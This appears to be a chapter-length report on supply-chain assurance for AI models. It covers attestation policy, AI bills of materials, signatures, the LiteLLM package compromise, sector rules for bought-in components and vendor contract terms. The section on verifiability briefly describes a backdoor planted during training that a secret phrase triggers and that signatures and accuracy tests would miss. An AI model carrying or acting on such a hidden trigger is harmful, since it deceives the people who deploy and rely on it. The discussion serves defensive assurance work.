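For a few years, US federal agencies had to obtain a signed form from a supplier before using certain software. The form stated that the supplier followed practices drawn from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which lists practices such as protecting the machines that build software and checking code for known flaws. The form was a response to the SolarWinds attack and several smaller ones, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*.

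Two law firms' accounts, Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) and Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), describe how the requirement was introduced and how OMB, the White House budget office, later rescinded it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Executive Order 14028 tells NIST to issue guidance on secure development and agencies to buy accordingly |
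| February 2022 | NIST publishes the current version of the SSDF |
| September 2022 | OMB memo M-22-18 requires agencies to collect self-attestations |
| June 2023 | OMB memo M-23-16 extends the deadlines and narrows the scope |
| March 2024 | CISA issues the final common form and opens an online repository for it |
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14144 plans to write attestation into procurement rules |
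| June 2025 | Executive Order 14306 drops that plan |
| January 2026 | OMB memo M-26-05 cancels both earlier memos |

Since January 2026, the common form for secure software attestation has been optional. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) notes that agencies can now set their own requirements. They may still ask for the form or an SBOM. CISA's SBOM guidance, published in July 2026, created no new requirements.

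In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) gave three reasons for the policy change. The old policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that favoured compliance over real security spending. It had also kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own risks, and it had ignored insecure hardware.

The first complaint has some merit, because a supplier's statement about its own methods is weak evidence when nobody checks it, and a careless company can easily sign a form. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* reports that CISA also exempted third-party components built into a supplier's product. If a firm had sold a federal agency a chatbot built on another company's model, the agency would apparently not have needed an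 attestation for the model.

But Vought's memo offers no evidence about whether the form improved security, and the replacement has its own drawbacks. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) expects an ad hoc approach to leave suppliers less certain of what agencies want. A common form also let the government bargain as one customer. A small agency asking a large supplier for evidence alone has much less leverage, the same problem most API customers have.

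In a memo, Vought made each agency head "ultimately responsible" for the security of software on the agency's network and told agencies to validate their suppliers' security. GAO had taken the same view of the FBI's use of outside systems. The memo assigns the duty clearly but leaves each agency to negotiate for the information needed to fulfil it.

### Bills of materials, signatures and cards for models

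In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) adapted the software bill of materials (SBOM) to AI. Its voluntary guidelines group the entries into seven clusters: the SBOM itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security, and key performance indicators. For each model, the SBOM should give a name, a version, a producer, a hash of the weights or other model files, and a description of known limitations and *lineage*, meaning the earlier models it derives from. For the system, it should identify the outside APIs the product uses and the intended area of application. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests the guidelines could help companies meet some legal duties in the EU.

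Some of these entries would have given integrators information they otherwise struggled to get. If Cursor had published an accurate lineage entry for Composer 2, customers would have learned about Kimi K2.5 without anybody intercepting the software's traffic. If an entry for Claude Sonnet 4 had named the host, the furniture shop would have known which of the three fault rates applied to its chatbot in 2025. But the entries are only useful if the producer fills them in truthfully.

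Developers can sign models too. A large model usually consists of many files, so a developer can hash each one and sign the list of hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research which found that provenance information on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, is often incomplete and rarely signed. They also report that in February 2024 researchers found about a hundred models on the site that could run malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A signature lets a user reject a fake copy of a well-known model, but it doesn't make an unknown signer trustworthy. If a hosting company compresses a model's weights, the new file has a different hash, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

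A *model card* is a developer's description of a model's intended use, performance and limitations. A *system card* is a longer version that usually covers safety tests and the safeguards around the model. Of these records, cards are the most relevant to accuracy but the hardest to check, because they summarise tests that the developer chose and ran. Still, integrators can learn things from a supplier's document that no practical test would show them. For example, Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard became public through Anthropic's documentation.

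API customers usually cannot check a model's hash or signature because they do not have the file. CISA tells people who write SBOMs to mark a hash as unknown if they do not have the file, so the software firm would have to write "unknown" for the model, the most important part of the furniture shop's chatbot. The developer could send the firm a hash of its weights, but the firm could not compare it with the model that answers its requests, so it would have to rely on the developer's word or on statistical tests of the output.

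### Four gaps between software and models

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that even a supplier that wanted to prove everything about a model could not do so with existing tools for ordinary software. They describe four gaps.

The first, *verifiability*, means that an outsider can confirm that a component is what its producer claims. For ordinary software, the outsider can repeat the build and compare hashes. This does not work for training, because small differences in the order of the chips' calculations and in rounding add up over millions of steps. Two untampered runs of the same training procedure produce different weights, so a mismatch does not show that the producer's claim is false. Suppose an attacker took over a developer's training machines and planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase switches on. The developer would sign the model as usual, and its attestations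 would all be valid. Ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal the backdoor either, because they would not include the phrase.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose a partial solution to this problem. Steps such as preparing the data and compressing the finished model can give identical results each time, so outsiders could repeat them and compare hashes. Only the training would then depend on attestation. Special hardware that signs a record of what it ran could strengthen this attestation, but it is not yet available at the scale of the largest training runs.

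*Versioning* means being able to hold every part of a system at a known version and return to it later. Programmers do this with a *lock file*, which lists the exact version and hash of each package. But an AI product also depends on relationships between its parts that no lock file records. For example, the filter in the shop's chatbot might keep only the first sentence of each reply, and the software firm might have relied on the model usually putting the general rule first. If an update made the model put the exception first, every part would still work, but customers would see the wrong returns period. The firm could restore its own earlier software but not the supplier's earlier model. Many suppliers offer pinned versions, so Cesarano and Monperrus go too far when they write that API customers have no version to select, but the supplier still decides how long to keep those versions.

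Their third property, *observability*, is the ability to notice a change in behaviour and trace it to a cause. They imagine a company whose question-answering system gets worse over two weeks in which staff rebuilt its search index, tightened a filter and edited the model's instructions. The usual monitoring tools don't show which change to reverse. They propose labelling every reply with the version of each part that produced it. The software firm could do this for its documents, instructions and filters, but for the rented model it could record only the name that the API returned.

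*Traceability* is the ability to list everything that went into a model and everything that others later made from it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible, but no record listed all of those models. Many models also have several parents, because developers merge models or train one on another's output. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, SLSA and in-toto cannot yet represent such family trees, and model cards describe each model separately. Developers may also keep their sources private to protect trade secrets or avoid lawsuits.

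The two researchers assembled a set of 48 open-source projects that together cover every stage from data collection to monitoring. The projects depend directly on 4,664 packages, and the total rises to 11,508 when those packages' own dependencies are included. The set contains about 392 million lines of code, and the dependencies add nearly four lines for every line in the projects themselves.

There may be no company that runs this exact set, and a firm that rents its model needs much less, but the count omits the indirect dependencies of projects written in C and C++. If a reviewer spent only ten minutes on each of the 11,508 packages, the review would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly a working year. Some packages would change long before the review ended, which is a good reason to want machine-readable records.

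### A signed model that gives wrong answers

Suppose the software firm stops renting a model and downloads an open one to run on its own machines. It now has a file to check. The hash matches, the signature is valid, and the AI bill of materials lists every dataset, package and earlier model. None of the listed parts has a known security flaw. According to the model card, the model answered 94% of 1,000 test questions correctly.

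Suppose the model gets 95% of simple questions right but only 50% of questions about rules with exceptions, such as a returns period that is longer for faulty goods. The developer's test contained few questions about such rules, but 30% of the shop's customers ask one.

| | Developer's test | Sample of the shop's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 980 | 140 |
| Questions about exceptions | 20 | 60 |
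| Correct answers to simple questions (95%) | 931 | 133 |
| Correct answers about exceptions (50%) | 10 | 30 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.1% | 81.5% |

At 2,000 questions a month, the chatbot would give about 370 wrong answers, and every supply-chain record would still be accurate. The signature shows that the firm has the same file the developer released, so the firm's copy has the same weakness in handling exceptions. Only a test on questions like the shop's own could have revealed how much that weakness mattered there.

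If the model card had reported the 50% figure separately, the firm would have known what to test and could not reasonably have claimed ignorance if it launched the chatbot anyway. If the developer knew about the weakness and left it out, a saved copy of the card would be evidence of that omission. In such a dispute, the hash would also let an investigator confirm which model was running when the shopper received the wrong answer.

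### What records could have caught at LiteLLM

The best reason to keep these records is that they can expose problems that tests of a model's answers cannot. For example, an integrator might connect its product to a rented model using LiteLLM, a popular open-source package that lets a program call many suppliers' models in the same way. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. The malware stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets.

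The attackers probably got in through a security tool. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM checked its software for flaws with a scanner called Trivy but had not pinned it to a specific version. A compromised release of Trivy ran in the same environment as LiteLLM's publishing credentials, which apparently allowed the attackers to steal them. LiteLLM was therefore both a supplier and an integrator that had not checked a component.

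The accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure fits the downloads better. Programmers normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so there would be only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, even if every one fetched a malicious version. In 152 minutes there would normally be about 258,000, and the malicious downloads would be about 46% of that total. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations took the newest version available.

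Each kind of record could have done something different.

| Record | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Kept an existing product on a clean version |
| SBOM | Shown which products contained a malicious version, once somebody had reported it |
| Build provenance | Revealed that the release had not come through the official build |
| Signature | Exposed a fake release, if the attackers had not also obtained the signing key |
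| Comparison with the source code | Revealed code in the package that was missing from the public source |
| Self-attestation | Probably nothing on the day |

Lock files protected LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program with its dependencies, by fixing the versions it used. However, a locked product does not receive urgent repairs automatically. As a compromise, PyPI suggests that programmers wait a few days before installing new releases but exempt security fixes from the delay.

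An SBOM would have been useful once the malicious versions of LiteLLM were reported. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), a machine-readable warning, gives the package's standard identifier and the two malicious versions, so a program can search thousands of SBOMs for a match. This would have especially helped organisations that had never chosen LiteLLM but received it inside another package. However, an SBOM from the day before would have listed a clean version, and a product's SBOM doesn't cover the laptop on which a programmer tried the new release. Malware could steal credentials from that laptop even if the product never included the malware.

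Whether provenance would have caught the LiteLLM attack depends on how the attackers published the packages. Cesarano and Monperrus cite it as a case in which a legitimate build system produced malicious software with valid signatures. But LiteLLM said its initial evidence suggested that the attackers bypassed the official build and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* also treats the incident as a mismatch between source code and distributed package. If that is right, the malicious versions would have lacked a provenance record from the official build, and a buyer who insisted on one would have rejected them. The description by Cesarano and Monperrus fits the TanStack attack better.

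A missing record is suspicious only if earlier releases had one. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images and using PyPI's system for publishing from a verified build after the attack, so in March a buyer who insisted on provenance might have had to reject the genuine releases as well.

None of this concerned a model's accuracy. If the furniture shop's software firm had installed LiteLLM version 1.82.8, the chatbot could have answered all 200 test questions about returns correctly while the attackers copied the firm's API keys and cloud passwords. The shop would probably not have discovered the theft by talking to its chatbot. It would have needed the firm to know that LiteLLM was in the product and to tell the shop.

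## How banking, medicine and car making treat bought-in components

Banks, medical device makers and carmakers relied on parts they could not inspect long before language models existed, and each industry developed rules for doing so. All three sets of rules leave the integrator responsible for the finished product or service. They differ on what the supplier should do, and on what the integrator should do when the supplier won't answer questions.

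Suppose a developer sells access to a language model that turns free text into a structured record. A bank uses it to read loan applicants' payslips and record their monthly income. The maker of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, uses it to turn a doctor's typed order into a dose. A carmaker uses it to turn a driver's spoken request into a command. The developer won't disclose its training data or give an error rate for any of these uses, and it updates the model every few months.

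### Bank models, from SR 11-7 to its replacement

In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance on *model risk*, the risk of loss when a bank bases decisions on a model that is wrong or misused. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it. It covered bought models as well as a bank's own. As GARP (2015), an association of risk managers, summarised it, a bank should require the vendor to explain the model's components, design and intended use. A bank that could not see the code had to rely more on other methods:

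- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's predictions with what later happened to the bank's own customers.
- *Benchmarking* compares the model's output with another model's output on the same cases.
- *Sensitivity analysis* changes the inputs to see whether the output moves sensibly.

The bank also needed a contingency plan in case the vendor withdrew the model or went out of business. RiskSpan's *Validating Vendor Models* suggests that a second model the bank runs for comparison can double as the backup.

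For outcomes analysis, a bank needs only the model's predictions from the vendor. Suppose a bought credit model predicts that 2% of a bank's 5,000 borrowers will default within a year. If the model is right, the bank should expect about 100 defaults, and the number would usually fall between 80 and 120. If 150 borrowers default, the model is almost certainly underestimating the risk, though the cause might be a recession rather than a design flaw. The bank has to wait a year for this evidence and learns nothing about the applicants it turned down.

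In April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7. The principles in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still apply when a vendor withholds its code, data or methods. Sound practice includes understanding how the vendor designed the model and what data it used, having someone inside or outside the bank validate the model, and monitoring whether it remains accurate. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it adds controls, such as limits on the model's use. The section on vendors no longer calls for a contingency plan.

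The new guidance is also much weaker than this list suggests. It mainly applies to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bought statistical formula for predicting defaults but not the language model that reads the payslips. The agencies left banks to decide on suitable controls for such tools as part of their general risk management.

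### Whether generative AI is now covered

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap in November 2026 by giving its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026). It calls these systems "super intelligence", in line with a recent executive order. Supplier risk is one of the framework's sixteen components. Examiners may expect stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. A payslip reader used in loan decisions would presumably get more attention than a tool that drafts internal notes.

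Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks, and that a bank may adapt its validation when it relies on a third party's model or one that changes continuously. The framework gives examiners questions to ask about the payslip reader but sets no test for the bank to pass.

Separate guidance covers the bank's purchase of the model, regardless of the type of technology. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies issued in 2023, applies to any business arrangement between a bank and another organisation. A bank's use of a third party "does not diminish its responsibility" to operate safely and obey the law. GAO applied similar reasoning to the FBI's use of state face recognition systems.

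The 2023 guidance covers suppliers that will not, or may not, share what a bank asks for. The bank should record what it could not find out and assess the resulting risks. It might then look for other evidence, add controls or monitoring, or choose another supplier. For the payslip reader, the bank could have staff check a random sample of payslips every month, plus every payslip where the model's figure differs from what the applicant declared.

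In September 2026, the agencies proposed to replace this guidance too. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a bank could decide that other factors "offset or compensate for" missing information, and examiners would take account of its "reasonable judgment". The proposal drops the 2023 lists of things to consider when negotiating a contract or monitoring a supplier, so banks would have less detailed advice on the evidence they need. They would still be liable for what their suppliers do in regulated banking activities. The agencies have extended the 16 November deadline for comments (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

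### Europe's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, also keeps financial firms fully responsible when they buy in technology. Unlike the US guidance, it is binding, and it gives firms some help getting information from suppliers.

DORA sets terms for a firm's technology contracts. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include performance targets, a right for the firm and its supervisor to inspect and audit the supplier, and a transition period for leaving. The supplier must also report developments that could seriously affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. A small bank can therefore tell a large supplier that the law requires an audit clause.

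European supervisors can also oversee the most important suppliers directly. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A supplier that does not cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

DORA mainly covers security and keeping services running, so the bank's exit plan and the supplier's recovery plan would be directly relevant if the language model went offline. But if the model stayed online and began reading annual pay as monthly pay, the bank would probably have to find the error itself, unless the contract's performance targets included accuracy.

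### Software of unknown provenance in medical devices

Medical device makers have a name for parts like the language model. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls them *software of unknown provenance* (SOUP). The term covers generally available software that nobody developed for use in a medical device, and older software without adequate records of how it was developed. A device maker may use SOUP if it follows steps that do not depend much on the supplier. For the infusion pump, they would work roughly as follows:

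1. *State what the part must do.* The pump maker records the model's name, supplier and exact version. It then writes requirements, such as extracting the drug, dose and unit from an order and returning an error if any is missing.
2. *Analyse what happens if it fails.* The maker considers wrong answers as well as crashes. If the model reads "1.0 mg" as "10 mg", the patient could receive ten times the intended dose.
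3. *Contain the failure.* Separate software rejects any dose outside the safe range for that drug, and a nurse compares the remaining doses with the original orders before the pump starts.
4. *Monitor known faults.* The maker reviews the supplier's published list of faults in that version, and assesses each update before using it.

In the second step, the standard requires device makers to classify the software by risk on the assumption that it will fail. The class then depends on how badly a failure could hurt someone, given the protections outside the software. Device makers therefore don't have to estimate the software's failure rate, which is difficult even with the source code, and a supplier cannot get its part into a lower class by quoting a high accuracy figure.

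Containment can keep most of a model's errors from reaching patients. Suppose the pump's users enter 10,000 orders a month and the model misreads 1%, or 100. The range check stops the 80 that are outside the safe range, and nurses catch 18 of the other 20, so two wrong doses reach patients. The pump maker can measure how well these protections work by deliberately entering wrong doses, without help from the model's developer.

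How well the protections work also depends on the kind of error. If an update left the error rate at 1% but put all 100 wrong doses within the safe range, the range check would stop none of them. Nurses who still caught 90% would miss ten, five times as many as before. The maker therefore needs to know when the model changes, even if its overall accuracy stays the same.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach in its guidance on off-the-shelf software, first issued in 1999 and last revised in 2023. A device maker that uses such software gives up control over how the supplier develops it but remains responsible for the device's safety and effectiveness. The maker should tell the FDA what the software is, what it does, how the maker knows it works, and how the maker will keep track of versions.

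For higher-risk devices, the FDA also wants assurance that the supplier's development methods were good enough, which may require an audit. If the device maker cannot get an audit and the risk is still high after it has done what it can to contain it, the FDA warns that the software may not be suitable for the device. This is clearer than anything in the bank guidance about suppliers that do not disclose information. The device maker also needs a plan for maintaining the software if the supplier stops supporting it.

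### General-purpose models inside devices

The FDA decides whether something is a medical device largely by its intended use. A company that builds a language model into a product for diagnosing rashes generally becomes a device maker, and has to show that the whole product is safe and effective. A developer that offers the same model for general purposes does not usually become a device maker just because somebody asks the model about a rash.

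In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI devices built on a pre-trained model to identify the model's training data and explain how they obtained the model. The pump maker could not identify the training data, because the developer won't disclose it. The maker could still test the finished pump on realistic orders, but it would have to persuade the FDA to accept those tests in place of the missing information.

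Updates are also a problem. A device maker can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists future changes to the software and explains how the maker will test them. Once the plan is approved, the maker doesn't need a new application for each listed change. This suits a company that retrains its own model on a schedule, but it helps little if a supplier changes the model for undisclosed reasons, because the device maker cannot describe the change in advance.

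Monitoring known faults is also harder for a rented model. A conventional software supplier can list bugs by version, but a language model's wrong answers rarely come from a single bug that its supplier can list and fix. The supplier's notices may come late, as Anthropic's did for the 2025 routing bug. A pump maker would be safer running a copy of an open model on its own machines, where only the pump maker could change it.

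### The safety element out of context in cars

Suppliers often design car parts before they know which car the parts will go into. Under ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles, such a part is a *safety element out of context*. The supplier designs it for an imagined vehicle and writes down its assumptions about how the part will be used. The carmaker must then confirm that each assumption holds for the real vehicle.

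The developer of the language model might supply a version for voice control with three assumptions. The carmaker's findings could look like this.

| Supplier's assumption | What the carmaker finds | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Other software will reject any command that is not on a fixed list | Its software does this | The carmaker records the test results as evidence |
| Cabin noise will stay below 75 decibels | Noise reaches 80 decibels on a motorway with a window open | The supplier tests the model at 80 decibels, or the carmaker disables voice control when a window is open |
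| The model will control only comfort functions, such as heating | The carmaker also wants drivers to turn off lane keeping by voice | The carmaker drops the feature, or the supplier repeats its safety analysis with the new function |

A part may still be usable when an assumption fails, but the carmaker and supplier must resolve the mismatch. The carmaker can change the car, the supplier can change the part, or the two can show that the difference does not matter. Each side has a task it can do, because the supplier knows what it designed the part for and the carmaker knows the car.

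The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, showed what can happen when nobody repeats this check for a new vehicle. Its guidance system reused software from Ariane 4, whose engineers had concluded that one value related to sideways speed could never grow too large for its allotted memory. That was true of Ariane 4, and the software worked as intended on that rocket. But Ariane 5 flew a different path and built up sideways speed faster. The value overflowed, and the rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds into the flight.

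The method requires a supplier willing to write down its assumptions. A developer of general-purpose models may have done none of the safety work that ISO 26262 expects. The carmaker could then use the standard's separate route for existing software, specifying what the component must do and testing it, including with faulty inputs. Or it could keep the model away from anything that affects safety, for example by letting it control the heating but not lane keeping.

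ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, but a language model's mistakes are seldom faults in the ordinary engineering sense. For example, a model can misinterpret a driver's speech without malfunctioning. Two other documents are therefore relevant. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles.

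### One component under three sets of rules

The table compares what each industry's rules would require for the same language model. The US entries for the bank describe guidance that supervisors do not enforce as such.

| | Bank: reading payslips | Pump maker: reading drug orders | Carmaker: voice control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who states what the model must do | The bank | The pump maker | The supplier states its assumptions, and the carmaker checks them |
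| What the supplier must do | In the US, only what the contract says; in the EU, allow audits if the function is critical or important | Nothing under IEC 62304 | Document its safety work and assumptions, if it offers the model as a safety element |
| What the integrator must do | Understand the risk, add controls and monitor the supplier | Analyse failures, contain them, test the pump and track known faults | Confirm every assumption and test the car |
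| If the supplier will not disclose | Record the gap, then find other evidence, add controls or change supplier | Contain the risk, or do not use the model if the remaining risk is too high | Test the model as existing software, or keep it away from safety functions |
| If the supplier changes the model | Check that it is still accurate | Assess the change before using it, and possibly apply to the FDA again | Repeat every check that the change could affect |
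| Who is responsible for the result | The bank | The pump maker | The carmaker for the car, and the supplier for its own safety work |

The pump maker's rules require the least from the supplier, because the developer of a SOUP component may not know that its software is in a medical device. This makes them the easiest to apply to a model behind an API, though unannounced changes to the model remain a problem. The carmaker's rules produce better information but work only if the supplier takes part.

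### Firms too weak to get the evidence

The three industries share the principle that a firm can outsource work but not responsibility for the result. Without this principle, a bank could reduce its responsibility by choosing suppliers that disclose nothing, which would make a secretive supplier worth more than an open one.

Small banks have a serious objection because most depend on a *core provider*, a company that runs their accounts and payments, and have little choice of one. The OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025) cites a survey in which the three largest providers served more than 70% of US deposit-taking institutions in 2022, and the largest alone served 42%. Banks told the OCC that leaving a provider is expensive and that non-disclosure agreements stop them from comparing prices and contract terms. Regulators also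 said in September 2026 that core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their checks (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*).

The advice to consider another supplier may not help these banks. *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that an exit strategy means little to a bank that can't leave. If the core provider adds a language model to its software, the bank may have to accept the model. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that community bank executives want regulatory standards for the added risk from their vendors' AI.

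Small banks also have less data to test a model with. The credit model described earlier predicts a 2% default rate when the true rate is 3%. The bank with 5,000 borrowers sees 150 defaults instead of the predicted 100 and knows that something is wrong. A bank with 200 borrowers sees six instead of four. Six or more defaults would occur about 21% of the time even if the model were right, so the small bank can't tell whether the model is wrong or the extra defaults are due to chance. A bigger compliance department or a more cooperative vendor wouldn't solve this, because the bank would still have too few borrowers.

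Twenty-five such banks would have 5,000 borrowers between them and could detect the error by pooling their results. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, has a similar plan. Its term sheet, *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), describes a voluntary body that would assess a supplier once and let many banks reuse the results. The law firm Clark Hill explains that the body would also monitor suppliers after certifying them.

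A shared assessment cannot cover everything. Mittal (2026) argues in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin* that certification cannot account for the risks specific to two companies working together. The pooled default figures have the same limitation. They might show that the credit model is accurate on average across the 25 banks, even though it handles borrowers' incomes badly at one bank in a farming town. That bank would still have to look at its own cases, but it could concentrate on how its borrowers differ from the others' instead of evaluating the whole model.

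The objection has less force for the pump maker and the carmaker than for a small bank. A small bank cannot operate without software for its accounts, so holding it responsible for that software does not give it a realistic way to refuse a bad product. A small pump company may also be unable to get answers from a large developer, but it can read drug orders with simpler software or leave the feature out. Patients should not have to accept a more dangerous pump because its maker had little bargaining power.

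When an integrator can't realistically refuse a component, somebody with more power has to examine the supplier. US bank regulators already have some of that power. The OCC reminded core providers that it can examine certain services they perform for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association wants regulators to examine more suppliers and help develop shared standards for checking them. The OCC lists AI among the essential services that banks buy, but it is less clear how far it can examine a developer whose model reaches the bank inside another company's product.

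## What contracts say about untested components

Most integrators depend on their contract with the supplier, usually the supplier's standard one, because they have no equivalent of a bank examiner who can question the supplier for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all decline to promise that a model's answers will be accurate, and leave the customer to judge them.

### Standard terms for API customers

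Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. The OpenAI column below follows the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. ConductAtlas's copy of a later version, dated 1 January 2026, has the same liability cap and the same right to leave after a reduction in service. Google applies both its general API terms (2021) and its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) to the Gemini API.

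To *indemnify* somebody is to cover the cost of claims that other people bring against them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty of accuracy | None | None, but the service must match its documentation | None |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Amount paid in the previous 6 months, or a repeat of the service if Google prefers |
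| Supplier indemnifies customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Nothing |
| Customer indemnifies supplier for | Claims about its inputs or prohibited uses | Claims about its application, its content or prohibited uses | Claims about misuse or the content it sends |
| Customer's duty to evaluate outputs | Judge whether they suit the use, and warn users | Sole responsibility for checking accuracy | Choose suitable factuality tools and use discretion |
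| Notice of model changes | None promised | Only if an update "materially reduces" functionality | None promised |
| Testing and audit | No benchmarking clause | No benchmarking clause; a security audit report once a year on request | Limits on analysing answers that draw on Google Search |

OpenAI's promise about its documentation is the nearest thing to a quality guarantee in the table. It would help an integrator if a documented feature did not work, but it would probably not help the furniture shop with a wrong returns period, because the same agreement rules out any guarantee of accurate output.

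Anthropic's customers must also tell their own users to check factual statements independently. The shop would have to tell shoppers to look up the returns policy themselves, which removes much of the reason for having a chatbot.

The indemnities favor the supplier. A supplier's indemnity covers claims such as copyright infringement, so it would not pay for a mistaken refund. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also exclude output that the customer has modified or combined with other companies' products, as most integrators do. If a shopper sued OpenAI over a wrong answer from the chatbot, the software firm would have to cover OpenAI's costs, and the liability cap does not apply to indemnities. OpenAI's liability to the firm for the same answer would normally be capped.

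An OpenAI customer who receives notice of a reduced service has five business days to decide whether to leave. A customer who committed to a minimum spend may still owe the rest of it. The notice clause also refers to functionality, and a model that gives more wrong answers about returns arguably still has all its functions. Anthropic agrees to email customers when it changes its commercial terms, but those terms contain no similar promise about changes to the model.

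Some integrators are not allowed to use the service at all. Google forbids any use of the Gemini API that requires clearance from a medical device regulator, so the pump maker could follow every step of the medical software standard and still breach its contract. Google also tells customers not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including in transport.

### Buying through a cloud company

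Google Cloud sells access to Google's models and other developers' models under separate terms. It lets a customer run benchmark tests itself but forbids it to have a third party run them. The customer may publish results only if it includes everything needed to repeat the test and lets Google benchmark the customer's public products. If "benchmark" covers accuracy tests, a small firm without specialists could not hire an auditor to run one.

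Google Cloud ordinarily caps its liability at 12 months' fees, or $5,000 for free services, according to SaaSGuard (2026), an automated review of contract terms. For preview models, the cap is that amount or $25,000, whichever is lower, and Google may change or withdraw the model without notice. Google Cloud's *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS* generally bar commercial use of previews but exempt several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. An integrator can therefore use an exempt preview in a live product, but with less protection than usual.

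Google Cloud gives customers more time to migrate. ConductAtlas lists a promise of 12 months' notice before Google Cloud discontinues a service or a material function. This notice applies to withdrawal, but a model's answers can change while the model is still available.

A cloud company may indemnify customers for its own models but not for the others it hosts. In an April 2026 list, since replaced, Google Cloud (2026) listed only Google's own foundation models as covered by its generative AI indemnity. A firm that rented Claude through Google would apparently have needed to get that protection elsewhere.

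### Who bears a $2 million loss

Suppose a furniture chain builds its own chatbot and pays a developer $60,000 a year, with liability capped at 12 months' fees. After a model update, the chatbot starts promising ninety-day returns, and honouring those promises costs the chain $2 million.

The chain can recover at most $60,000, or 3% of its $2 million loss. To recover even that, it must show that the developer broke a promise or was negligent, which is difficult when the developer made no promise about accuracy. The developer may also argue that part of the loss is indirect, and the contract excludes indirect losses altogether.

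The liability cap depends on what the customer has already paid. A chain that had used the model for two months, at $5,000 a month, could recover at most $10,000. Under Google's six-month cap, a customer that had paid the same rate for a year could recover up to $30,000.

Now suppose the chain buys the chatbot from a software firm for $150,000 a year, and the firm pays the developer the $60,000. The chain's contract is with the firm, and the firm's is with the developer. The table compares the possible outcomes, assuming the firm can afford to pay.

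| Arrangement | Chain bears | Software firm bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain rents the model directly and proves a breach | $1,940,000 | – | $60,000 |
| Chain rents directly but cannot prove a breach | $2,000,000 | – | $0 |
| Firm is liable up to 12 months' fees, and so is the developer | $1,850,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Firm is liable without a cap, and the developer up to its cap | $0 | $1,940,000 | $60,000 |
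| Firm disclaims accuracy, and the chain cannot prove a breach | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

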